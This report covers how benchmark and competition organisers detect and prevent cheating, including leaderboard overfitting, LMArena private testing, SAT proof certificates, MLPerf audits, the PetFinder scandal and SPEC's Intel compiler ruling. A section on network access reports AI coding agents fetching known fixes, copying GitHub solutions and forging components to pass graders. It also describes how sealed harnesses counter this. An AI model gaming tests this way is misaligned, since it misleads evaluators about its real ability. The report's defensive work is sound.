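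A team therefore can't tell whether an unsuccessful submission was slightly better or much worse than its best one. Random guesses soon stop yielding information, because each success makes the next one harder.

Blum and Hardt also prove a guarantee. Suppose a team makes *k* submissions to a leaderboard with *n* test examples, and chooses each one after seeing all the earlier results. With high probability, the displayed score differs from the true performance of the team's best submission by at most a constant times

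*(log k / n)^(1/3)*

On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions would multiply this error by 10 but increase the Ladder's bound by only 26%.

The guarantee is too weak to settle a close contest. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives an error of roughly four percentage points for 200 submissions and 100,000 images, far more than the 0.24-point gap between Baidu and Google. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many test examples. Zheng estimates that a leaderboard accurate to 0.1 needs about 1,000 examples, and one accurate to 0.01 needs about a million.

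The Ladder also depends on knowing who is submitting. Zheng shows that if one entrant has *M* accounts, the bound becomes *(M log k / n)^(1/3)*, so 30 accounts would roughly triple it. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets the same information as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this problem by keeping a separate record for each rank instead of each team, so a submission has to beat the score at a given rank by the margin.

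Showing exact ranks instead of scores isn't enough either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and watches whether one account overtakes the other. Each time that happens, it confirms a correct answer, and the attacker can eventually work out all the correct answers.

Honest entrants might not lose much under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and ranked them with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking was very close to Kaggle's, and the few changes of place in the top ten were not statistically significant. Even in Kaggle's ranking, the leading public submission differed significantly from only two of the next nine after correction for multiple comparisons. Zheng later found an attack on this self-adjusting version, so a fixed margin seems safer.

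### How often overfitting happens on Kaggle

Most entrants aren't trying to extract the answers, as these attacks do, but they may still overfit, adapting a system so closely to the public examples that it scores higher on them than on new ones. Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, by comparing public and private scores.

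Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In most of the 34 accuracy-scored contests they studied in the most detail, the average gap between public and private scores was within two percentage points. The gaps went in both directions about equally, as they would by chance. Five contests had larger gaps, but four of them had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth did not split its public and private examples at random. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

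The best entries showed slightly more overfitting. In one of the four largest contests, the top 10% of submissions did about one point better on the public examples than on the private ones, and in another they did about one point worse. According to statistical tests, large gaps were also more common than chance alone would explain in most of these four contests, especially among the top submissions.

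Roelofs and colleagues conclude that limits on test reuse may do less for reliability than people assume. This is reasonable when judging whether a model works at all, but a one-point error matters when the leading entries are a quarter of a point apart. The contests also took place under Kaggle's usual restrictions, so the results can't show what would happen without them. Teams had a limited number of submissions and knew that the private score would decide the prizes, so they had good reason not to chase the public score.

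Blum and Hardt had already suggested another explanation, that researchers may in effect apply the Ladder to themselves by taking notice of a score only when it clearly beats their previous best. An organiser can't count on this when a small lead brings publicity, as the Baidu case suggests. Keeping a private test set and a submission limit therefore seems sensible even if most entrants would behave well without them.

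### Private testing on LMArena

The chatbot leaderboard Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) has no fixed test set. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 50 points above another wins about 57% of the votes between them.

New prompts arrive constantly on LMArena, so nobody can memorise the test. But companies can try unreleased models there under code names and see the results privately. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

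In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how companies used this option. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The companies didn't have to publish all these results, so they could release only the best one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

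In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says the policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The response also objects that an original plot showing gains of over 100 points reflected an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero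 as new votes arrive.

The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, about 21 points either way, so LMArena is right that their ratings don't show a real difference. But a company that can publish the higher rating benefits from this noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high. More votes would reduce this error, which may explain LMArena's lower figure.

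The larger gains in the simulation probably require variants that differ from each other. If they do differ, the winner is better at pleasing LMArena's voters. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". But the rating can mislead readers who take it as a measure of general ability, or who assume that they can use the model that earned it. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

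Private tests also give entrants data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's test prompts, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Prompts from one month help predict the next month's, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

To estimate the value of this data, the researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in their share of LMArena data. The version trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The version trained on 70% LMArena data won 49.9% but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't apply directly to the live site. The experiment still suggests that a company can learn what the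 leaderboard rewards without making its model better elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant, including the private ones, and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple private variants "subject to our system's constraints" and gives no number. Arena shares the results and conversation data with the company, which may withdraw an unreleased model during testing.

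Arena's policy does account for variants that scored well in private testing by luck. If a company releases a model after testing it privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes work much like Kaggle's private leaderboard, because they played no part in choosing the variant. When a company puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, it must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

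New votes can't correct for steering, since the new voters probably have similar tastes to the earlier ones. A company can still test dozens of variants, study the conversations and release the version that voters like best. The policy doesn't require the company to disclose how many variants it tested.

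## Building enforcement into how entries are run

Arena has to trust a company's claim that the model on its leaderboard is the one the company will release. Organisers don't need such trust when they enforce a limit themselves, for example by stopping every solver after 5,000 seconds. Their tools can be faulty, but they can test them before the contest.

The strongest protection is a mechanical check of each answer, whoever produced it. Organisers can also run the entrants' programs themselves, hold back details of the test until entries are nearly final, or block an AI agent's access to places where it might find the answers.

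### Certificates for SAT answers

A formula in the SAT Competition is a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false", at least one of which must hold. A solver that finds a formula satisfiable prints a model, a set of values that makes every clause true. The output rules of SAT Competition (2026) allow a model to leave out some variables, as long as it contains at least one alternative from every clause and doesn't contradict itself. The checker only has to go through the clauses and confirm that the model satisfies each one.

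If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver has no such values to show, because its answer is a claim about every possible combination. It writes a proof instead. In the simplest kind, the proof is a list of new clauses, each of which follows from the formula and the earlier steps. The last is the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so can never be true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

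1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof has two steps. The first adds the clause "x", which the checker tests by assuming x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. The second step adds the empty clause. With x true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails, so no assignment of values works.

Real proofs are much longer. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* reports that a few runs in 2014 produced proofs of over 100 GB, the local storage limit. Solvers also use techniques that this simple test can't justify. The competition therefore adopted a richer format called DRAT, in which a step may add a clause that doesn't strictly follow, as long as adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A DRAT proof can also delete clauses that are no longer needed, which speeds up checking.

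The slow part of checking a proof is finding which earlier clauses justify each step. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) divides the work between two checkers. A fast, unverified checker finds the relevant clauses and adds them to the proof as hints. A second checker, which has been formally proved correct, then follows the hints without searching. Nobody has to trust the first checker, because the second rechecks every step.

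This precaution is worthwhile because proof checkers can have defects too. Philipp found defects in three checkers that could make them accept a false claim. One was drat-trim, which the SAT Competition used in 2014 to decide which answers counted. A new contest, ProoVer (2026), tests proof checkers from another branch of automated reasoning on 50 valid proofs and 50 "evil" ones, with 30 seconds per proof.

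### How proofs became compulsory

The SAT Competition (2011) had a separate track for solvers that could prove their unsatisfiable answers. In 2013, the competition required proofs in its sequential tracks for unsatisfiable problems. By 2016 the requirement also applied to the main track, where an unsatisfiable answer counted only with a valid DRAT proof (Balyo, Heule and Jarvisalo, *SAT Competition 2016*, 2017).

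A compulsory proof format can exclude good methods, because a solver may use sound reasoning that the format can't express. The organisers have therefore accepted more formats. In 2023 the SAT Competition let entrants choose between proof checkers for the first time. In 2026 they can choose DPR, GRAT or VeriPB, each with its own type of proof. VeriPB was designed for pseudo-Boolean problems, where clauses can contain arithmetic, and Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) describe CakePB, the formally verified checker used with it. A solver that still can't produce a certificate can enter the experimental track.

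Checking also takes a lot of computing time, and organisers have sometimes given checkers five hours to verify answers that solvers had one hour to find. This may be why the SAT Competition's parallel track requires solvers to supply a model when a formula is satisfiable but no proof when it isn't. A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer in that track is caught only if another solver finds a model, so it could earn full credit on a formula that no other solver can handle.

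Proofs also ensure that solvers in competitions "do not take unsound 'short-cuts'", as Biere (2022) noted in a talk. A wrong certificate disqualifies a main-track solver, but a correct one doesn't rule out sound short-cuts. A solver might recognise a formula from an earlier year and print a stored proof, or consist entirely of a rival's code, and the checker would still accept its answers. The competition therefore also needs new problems, published source code and rules on borrowing.

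Certificates aren't available for every kind of answer either. A checker can follow a plan action by action and confirm that it reaches the goal, but this doesn't show that the plan is optimal. Proofs for SMT solvers are harder still. Philipp notes that existing checkers for them either haven't been proven correct or cover only part of what the solvers do. SMT-COMP (2026) therefore tests models in a separate track.

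### Running the entrants' programs

When an answer has no certificate, organisers can at least control how a program produces it. In the numeric tracks of the 2026 International Planning Competition, for example, the organisers create a private code repository for each team, where the team can change its planner until the deadline. The code is hidden from rivals until the contest ends, when it becomes public.

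Each team also supplies a recipe for Apptainer, a tool that packages a program in a container with the software it needs. The organisers build the planner from this recipe and start it with a script that takes exactly three inputs: the domain file, the problem file and a name for the plan file. No team member is present to adjust the planner between problems. Because the organisers host the repositories, they can also easily compare a late bug fix with the original code.

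A container mainly ensures that a program runs the same way on a different machine. It doesn't by itself limit time, memory or network access, so organisers have to add those limits with other tools.

In Kaggle's code competitions, teams submit a notebook, a document containing runnable code, instead of a file of predictions. Kaggle runs the notebook on hidden test data, usually without internet access and with a time limit of several hours, often nine. Entrants may never see the test examples, whereas in the older format they had the examples without the answers and could label some by hand or run weeks of computation on them.

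Organisers who run the submitted code control only the final run. A notebook can still load a model trained on undeclared data unless the organisers retrain the entries themselves, as MineRL did. They control even less when an entry uses a commercial AI model, because they can run the harness but have to send each request to the company that provides the model.

### Information that arrives late

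Organisers can also hold back information until entrants have little time to exploit it. In March 2026, the SAT Competition (2026) published the script that would compile that year's problem set, with the previous year's submissions as test data. Entrants could study how the problems would be selected but could not see most of them, because other teams had not yet submitted them.

MLPerf's inference benchmark measures how fast a machine runs a trained model. Its organisers can't run the entries, so submitters test their own machines, some of which fill a data centre. They must use a standard program, the load generator, which sends queries to the machine and records its responses. A random seed, the number that starts the generator's random choices, determines which queries it sends and when. For enforcement, the organisers rely on releasing this seed late.

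If submitters knew the seed months ahead, they could tune their machines to that exact sequence. Under rules from 2024, the organisers of MLPerf distribute the seeds on the Friday before the week of the deadline, which leaves seven days. Submitters in the closed division must also run a set of compliance tests:

| Test | How it works | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| TEST01 | Records some of the answers during the speed test and compares them with those from the accuracy test | A system that gives worse answers when speed counts |
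| TEST04 | Compares the speed on repeated inputs with the speed on different ones | A system that stores answers and reuses them |
| TEST05 | Repeats the speed test with other random seeds | Tuning to the official seeds |
| TEST06 | Compares the number of tokens a language model reports with the text it produced | Inflated token counts, for instance from padding at the end of an answer |

The first of these tests samples some of the machine's answers during a speed run. The ordinary speed test doesn't check answers, because recording them all would slow the machine down. A dishonest submitter could therefore use an accurate model for the accuracy test and a faster, less accurate one for the speed test. Sampling makes this risky and slows the machine only slightly.

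The required tests varied by model in 2024. ResNet-50, an image classifier, required the first three tests, most other older models required TEST01 and TEST05, and Llama 2 70B required only TEST06. Two newer models, GPT-J and Stable Diffusion XL, had no required tests. Submitters run the tests themselves, so a determined cheat could falsify the results. But if a test shows a possible problem, the submitter has to explain it to the review committee, which does not have to prove a violation.

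### Network access for AI agents

An AI agent can break a rule that its developers meant to follow. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so an agent may be able to find the fix by searching the web. The repository it receives may even contain later versions of the code.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found such behaviour when it searched the transcripts of its own evaluations. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule, because either kind makes the score misleading. In late 2025, CAISI adopted two policies on network access:

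- Coding evaluations run fully offline.
- In cybersecurity evaluations, agents may install software packages and visit a list of approved sites.

The difference reflects how agents had used the internet. They used it most often to install packages. In security tasks, they also consulted documentation and, for some code-breaking problems, an online database of factorised numbers. A human expert would do the same, so a total ban would have made the test less realistic.

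CAISI also found that it had been running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about which to use, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading other people's transcripts. Two organisations could therefore have published scores for the same model and tasks that were obtained under quite different conditions.

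Some rules have to go in the agent's instructions because no filter can enforce them. CAISI rewrote several that were unclear, including those in CVE-Bench, where an agent attacks a program through a known vulnerability. The old instructions limited the agent to the information and files provided, and said that looking up public exploits or further details of the vulnerability would make it "fail the interview". Read literally, they also forbade downloading the program's source code, although CAISI considered doing so reasonable and realistic.

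The new rule allows the agent to download and inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. A second rule, missing from the old text, requires the agent to cause the damage through the vulnerability described, so crashing the target by some general method counts as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed transcripts.

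Clear instructions are fairer to models that obey them, but they don't enforce the rules. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that an evaluation's integrity can't depend on the tested system following instructions, and that evaluators must check isolation in every run because it can also fail.

### Three ways to seal a coding test

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 coding tasks from public repositories. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs the benchmark, it hides the repository's history from the agent and blocks five addresses on the code-hosting site GitHub. This is easy to set up, but it leaves the rest of the web open, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find other ways around these restrictions.

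Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, removes the history and blocks all network access except to approved package registries. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, sets the strictest limits. While the agent works, its container can reach only the AI model's address. Search tools that run outside the container are also turned off, since they would bypass the restriction.

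A list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of blocked ones because the organiser doesn't have to think of every site that might hold the answer. But restricting network access can create a different problem. Dan and colleagues found that some agents forged a software component they couldn't download. The forgeries worked in the agent's own container, where the original benchmark also graded the result.

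The revised benchmark saves only the agent's changes to the code, applies them to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there. Changes elsewhere in the agent's container no longer affect the grade, and all the forgeries that relied on them failed. The grader also restores any test files the agent has changed. This replaced an instruction not to edit the tests, so the rule no longer depends on the agent obeying it. A forged component inside the submitted code could still get through, so Dan and colleagues inspect submissions for those separately.

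### How far scores fell

The measured effect of blocking access ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, found that performance dropped by about 15% when Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets, was blocked, but only on questions where an agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers. The figure is often cited without that restriction, as in NIST's summary.

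On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the three search agents in the study found copies of only about 3.4% of them. If accuracy on those questions fell by 15 points, the overall score would fall by about half a point. That could still change the order of competitors with similar scores, and copies on other sites may also have helped the agents, but the effect is much smaller than the summary suggests.

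Coding agents have shown larger effects. In Cursor's 2026 study, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared scores in a standard harness with scores in the company's sealed one:

| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Sealed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
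| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Open access changed both the ranking and the apparent rate of progress. On the multilingual benchmark, Composer 2.5 was just ahead of GPT-5.4 in the standard harness but 3.6 points behind in the sealed one. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access and by 6 without it.

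Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the Claude and GPT models, so it has an interest in how they compare. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says the company doesn't consider that model's standard score reliable. Cursor also has its own benchmark, based on private code, which looks better if public ones look worse. The size of the drops depended on the prompts, and the task images predated a SWE-bench fix to remove later code from its repositories.

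An automated review found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55 of its 87.1 points. Sealing the test lowered its score by only 14.1 points. If all the lost points came from those tasks, the model could solve roughly three quarters of them without looking anything up.

Dan and colleagues report something similar. An unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those (about two thirds) when they blocked the site. An organiser can count lookups in a transcript to see how often agents broke the rules, but needs a second run with those sources blocked to get an idea of how much the lookups helped.

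### What a sealed test misses

When scores drop in a sealed test, only part of the drop comes from preventing cheating. The seal also removes documentation, discussions of similar faults and other material that a programmer would use. Cursor's comparison can't separate the two effects, because its sealed harness blocks nearly everything at once.

In Han and colleagues' experiments with search agents, one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly tripled with search on. When they restricted searches to pages from before the benchmark's release, which shouldn't contain copies of it, scores fell but stayed well above those without search. The date filter was imperfect because some pages lack the information it relied on. Even so, most of the benefit of searching probably didn't come from leaked answers, and an offline test would have excluded this legitimate benefit too.

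Some tasks need internet access, so *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) left it on for Terminal-Bench 2 but turned it off for two versions of SWE-bench. Other tasks work offline only after careful preparation. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 team added missing components to the task images and told agents in some instructions that they had no network access. With these changes, agents can score well even when network access is strictly blocked. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 revised tasks.

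## Reading code and results to find violations

Sealing a test stops an agent from fetching answers while it works, but it doesn't show whether a submitted program already contained the answers or uses a trick that works only on the benchmark. Such a program can keep to every time limit, run without a network and reproduce its score on the organisers' machine, so somebody has to find out where the score came from.

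Organisers can check code and results for violations themselves, but they often have many entries and few staff. Rivals know the field and have a motive to look. Auditors can ask for access to a machine. People who later use a winning program have to understand it well enough to run it on new data, and in one well-known case they discovered a cheat this way.

### Four weeks of review at MLPerf

MLPerf submitters test their own machines, so the benchmark relies mainly on rival submitters to find violations. Under the 2024 rules, each submitter can see all the other submissions and must review at least one. The organisers rank submitters by number of results and pair them off from the top, so the two with the most results review each other. If the number of submitters is odd, the last three form a group.

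The deadline is a Friday, and publication follows 26 days later:

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Submitters read each other's code and file objections by Friday |
| 2 | Owners respond on Monday; the committee decides the easy cases on Tuesday and the hard ones on Thursday |
| 3 | The committee settles the scores on Tuesday; final code is due on Wednesday, the last chance to withdraw |
| 4 | MLCommons publishes the results and code on Wednesday |

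An objection must cite the offending lines, the rule they break and, where relevant, the lines of the organisers' reference version that they fail to match. This discourages vague complaints, but it also means that nobody can object to an implausible score without finding its cause within a week.

Each objection carries the name of the company that filed it. Other companies can add their names, and the objection lapses if all of them withdraw before the deadline. If the entry's owner accepts the objection, they start on a fix. Otherwise the committee looks for what the rules call "grudging consensus" and votes if it can't reach it. If the committee upholds the objection, it gives some guidance on an acceptable fix. The objector then checks the fix. If the two sides still disagree, the committee can accept the fix or have the entry withdrawn or moved to the open division. It may also overlook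 faults that barely affect the result.

Reviewers can't read all the code behind a submission. An inference submitter may explain parts of a system in prose or pseudo-code. Systems in the available category may depend on software that customers can get only in compiled form, and research systems may use private programs that the submission identifies only by a checksum, a number that changes if the file does. If a violation is inside such a program, an objector may have no line of code to cite.

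### Why competitors vote on their own cases

Each submitting company has one vote on the committee, even on objections to its own entry. MLPerf calls this a balance of interests and defends it as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. If only the accused company had to abstain, its accuser and every other company that would move up the ranking could still vote. Committee members from outside the submitting companies vote only to break a tie. If none of them is able and willing to, a random number generator decides.

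When two companies disagree, their votes cancel out and the others decide. This works less well if many submitters depend on the same supplier. Suppose 11 of 20 submitters sell servers with one company's chips and software. An objection to that software would threaten all 11 submitters' results, and together they could vote it down. MLPerf gives a company and its affiliates only one vote, but a supplier's customers each get their own vote. Members vote openly, so the other submitters would at least notice if they voted as a bloc.

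MLPerf's review committee keeps its agenda, discussions, votes and specific decisions confidential. The reasons are probably commercial, since submissions can involve unreleased products and a company could use an unproven objection to a rival's entry in its marketing. Confidentiality also makes it easier to admit and correct a mistake, which suits MLPerf's stated aim of ensuring fairness rather than disqualifying competitors.

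Because MLPerf keeps objections confidential, outsiders can't find out how many succeeded or whether the committee treated similar cases alike. The committee's decisions don't set precedents either, although it is supposed to turn them into explicit rules. ImageNet, by contrast, published its count of Baidu's accounts and submissions, so readers could judge the ruling. Secrecy seems justified before results are published but much less so afterwards. MLPerf could publish a short, anonymous summary of each objection it upheld without revealing any company's plans.

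Because the code becomes public with the results, outsiders can still look for violations the committee missed. Any MLCommons member may object to a published result. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest to write a brief report, which is also confidential.

Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may call a result that MLCommons has reviewed "verified" or "official", but must call an unreviewed one "unverified". A verified result isn't necessarily comparable with others. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes the results that Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted to the April 2026 round as only partially comparable, because the companies used different configurations, models and scenarios.

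### Audits and the ban on detecting the benchmark

An auditor can examine the machine as well as the submission. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, describes a session of at least four hours, and sometimes several days, under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor connects to the machine remotely, or watches a shared screen while the company enters the commands the auditor asks for. The main steps are as follows:

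1. The auditor compares the hardware and software with the submitted description and asks the company to explain any differences in writing.
2. The auditor picks some benchmarks, at random if preferred, and has the company rerun them. The speed should be within about 2% of the submitted result.
3. The company explains how its system prepares the data, what it changes in the model and how it makes the model run faster.

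A rerun can expose an invented result or an undeclared change of machine, but not a system that cheats the same way every time. Jiang therefore also suggests altering the model slightly, such as by removing a layer. A system that follows the rules should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers stay good, the system has probably stored them instead of computing them. The auditor can also ask for evidence that the software speeds up other models, or the same model with different settings. Both tests work even when the auditor can't read the software's code.

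They enforce two bans that were already in the MLPerf (2019) rules for its inference benchmark. A system must not detect when it is being benchmarked and behave differently, and an implementation must not encode any information about the test inputs. The rules also ban more specific practices, such as storing answers, hard-coding the total number of queries, and using knowledge of the load generator to predict bursts of queries.

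The rules allow some tuning to the benchmark. Submitters may choose the numerical precision of each operation by hand, which requires close study of the particular model. They may also convert the model's weights to a more compact format, but the description of the conversion method must be far smaller than the weights it produces. Otherwise a submitter could present a complete set of replacement weights as a "method". MineRL limited file sizes for a similar reason.

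### The PetFinder contest

The Malaysian adoption site PetFinder.my held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would be adopted, based on their listings. When it announced the winners in April 2019, the site reported that 2,000 teams had taken part and that it would work with the winners to put their programs to use (PetFinder.my, 2019). BestPetting, a team of three, won first place and $10,000.

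Benjamin Minixhofer, a competitor who had placed sixth, volunteered to help integrate the winning programs into the site. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that this work exposed the cheat nine months after the contest closed. The team BestPetting had obtained the true answers for the test pets, probably by scraping Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and had hidden them in its program in encoded form. The program decoded them through layers of functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict" and "process". To avoid a suspiciously perfect result, the team inserted true answers for only one pet in ten. Minixhofer calculated that without these answers the team would have scored about 0.4275 and placed roughly 100th.

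Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with its report that the program inserted answers for one pet in ten. Correcting a random tenth of the predictions would remove about a tenth of the errors. If the score rises in proportion, it would go from 0.4275 to only about 0.485, and reaching 0.912 would mean removing some 85% of the errors. Either the program inserted far more answers than Vice reports, or 0.912 was not the winning score. PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, wrote that the team had used only some of the answers to keep its score "realistic". That description fits a score near 0.485 better, since 0.4275 was enough for about 100th place.

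Kaggle disqualified the team. It also permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its top-ranked competitors, because the evidence suggested that Pleskov was mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised, promised to return the prize money and said the motive had been to gain Kaggle ranking points. The software company H2O.ai, which had hired Pleskov after the contest, ended Pleskov's employment.

### Why the cheat lasted nine months

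Rerunning the winning code on the test set would not have exposed the violation, because the hidden answers would have produced the same score. A quick reading probably wouldn't have exposed it either, because the function names looked harmless. The other competitors had the strongest motive to read the code closely, but the rules didn't require winners to publish it.

The score may or may not have been a clue. A score of 0.912 should have prompted an immediate investigation, since a score less than half as high earned about 100th place, but one near 0.485 would have looked like an ordinary win.

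Minixhofer had to understand the program to use it on new pets, for which a list of old answers is useless. PetFinder.my could have used this fact for a simple check before paying the prize, by running the top programs on pets listed after the contest. BestPetting's program would have lost its advantage and fallen behind many of its rivals. Such a check should cover several programs, since new pets may be harder to predict for all of them. Better still, the organisers could have based the final ranking on later listings from the start, because competitors can't scrape answers that don't exist yet.

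Minixhofer proposed requiring winners to publish their solutions. Kaggle's rules required an open-source licence, which only governs what people may do with code once they have it. Minixhofer called this a loophole that even contest hosts misunderstood, and said closing it "would prevent these incidents in the future".

Publishing the winning programs would help, but it would not necessarily prevent violations. Several volunteers worked on the programs, and apparently only Minixhofer continued long enough to find the problem. Public code may get no closer attention, particularly after the prizes have been paid. A team that expects others to read its code can also hide answers more thoroughly, for instance by training a network to memorise them, so that they don't appear in the code. Some sponsors won't want to publish a program they have paid for.

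The proposal may be most useful as a deterrent, since a well-known competitor would have to worry about discovery for years. To catch cheats before awarding the prizes, an organiser could borrow from MLPerf and show the code to the other leading teams for a week. The runner-up would have a strong reason to read it closely.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

A violation can also be in software that the entrant didn't write. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium, publishes processor benchmarks. Its CPU 2017 suites consist of 43 programs in source code, and testers choose the compiler that translates them into instructions for the processor. A better compiler makes the programs run faster, so a result reflects both the compiler and the chip.

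SPEC's rules (2020) required any optimisation to benefit a wider class of programs than the benchmarks. SPEC admitted that it was sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation that happens to help a benchmark from one that targets only that benchmark.

In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a note to many results that week. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the total at more than 2,600 and listed the affected versions of Intel's compiler as 2022.0 to 2023.0. In the note on one result, for an xFusion server, SPEC (2023) states that the compiler improved performance on one benchmark, xalancbmk, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" for a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC would no longer publish results that used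 this optimisation, but kept the old ones "for historical reference".

In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, Intel said it respected the decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance for our customers". Intel neither admitted nor disputed the finding.

TechRadar cites estimates from the website Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9% in the speed test and about 4% in the rate test, which runs many copies of each program at once. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores, so a 9% gain from one program alone requires it to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰), and a 4% gain requires about 1.5 times.

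Anyone who looked at results for individual programs could see the change. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected result with one for a newer Intel chip that had nearly identical cores and a higher clock speed and was tested with a later compiler. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on xalancbmk.

All these results had passed SPEC's review before publication. SPEC has no independent auditors, and its rules rely on testers' honesty. Server makers such as xFusion ran many of the tests and may not have known what the compiler was doing. The xFusion page lists the same optimisation settings for every C++ program, so the settings would not have alerted a reviewer. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit, but SPEC didn't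 explain in its note how the discovery happened. By then, newer versions of the compiler no longer had the optimisation.

TechSpot wrote that Intel had cheated, but SPEC's note makes no claim about intent. Compiler developers may legitimately learn from benchmark programs, and ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* observes that results on the same hardware typically improve as a SPEC suite ages. Whatever Intel intended, the results were misleading for buyers whose programs wouldn't gain from the change.

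In May 2026, SPEC (2026) released a new version with 52 benchmarks. The run rules that SPEC published for it define a "benchmark special", an optimisation so narrowly tuned to a benchmark that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independent real-world code, and set out how to identify one:

- An optimisation **is** a special if the benchmark's name or other SPEC-specific information triggers it, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if it relies on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation.
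- It **is not** a special if it speeds up code from at least one independent real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it.
- If neither or both of these apply, SPEC turns to more subjective signs, such as whether the conditions that trigger the optimisation would reasonably occur in other programs.

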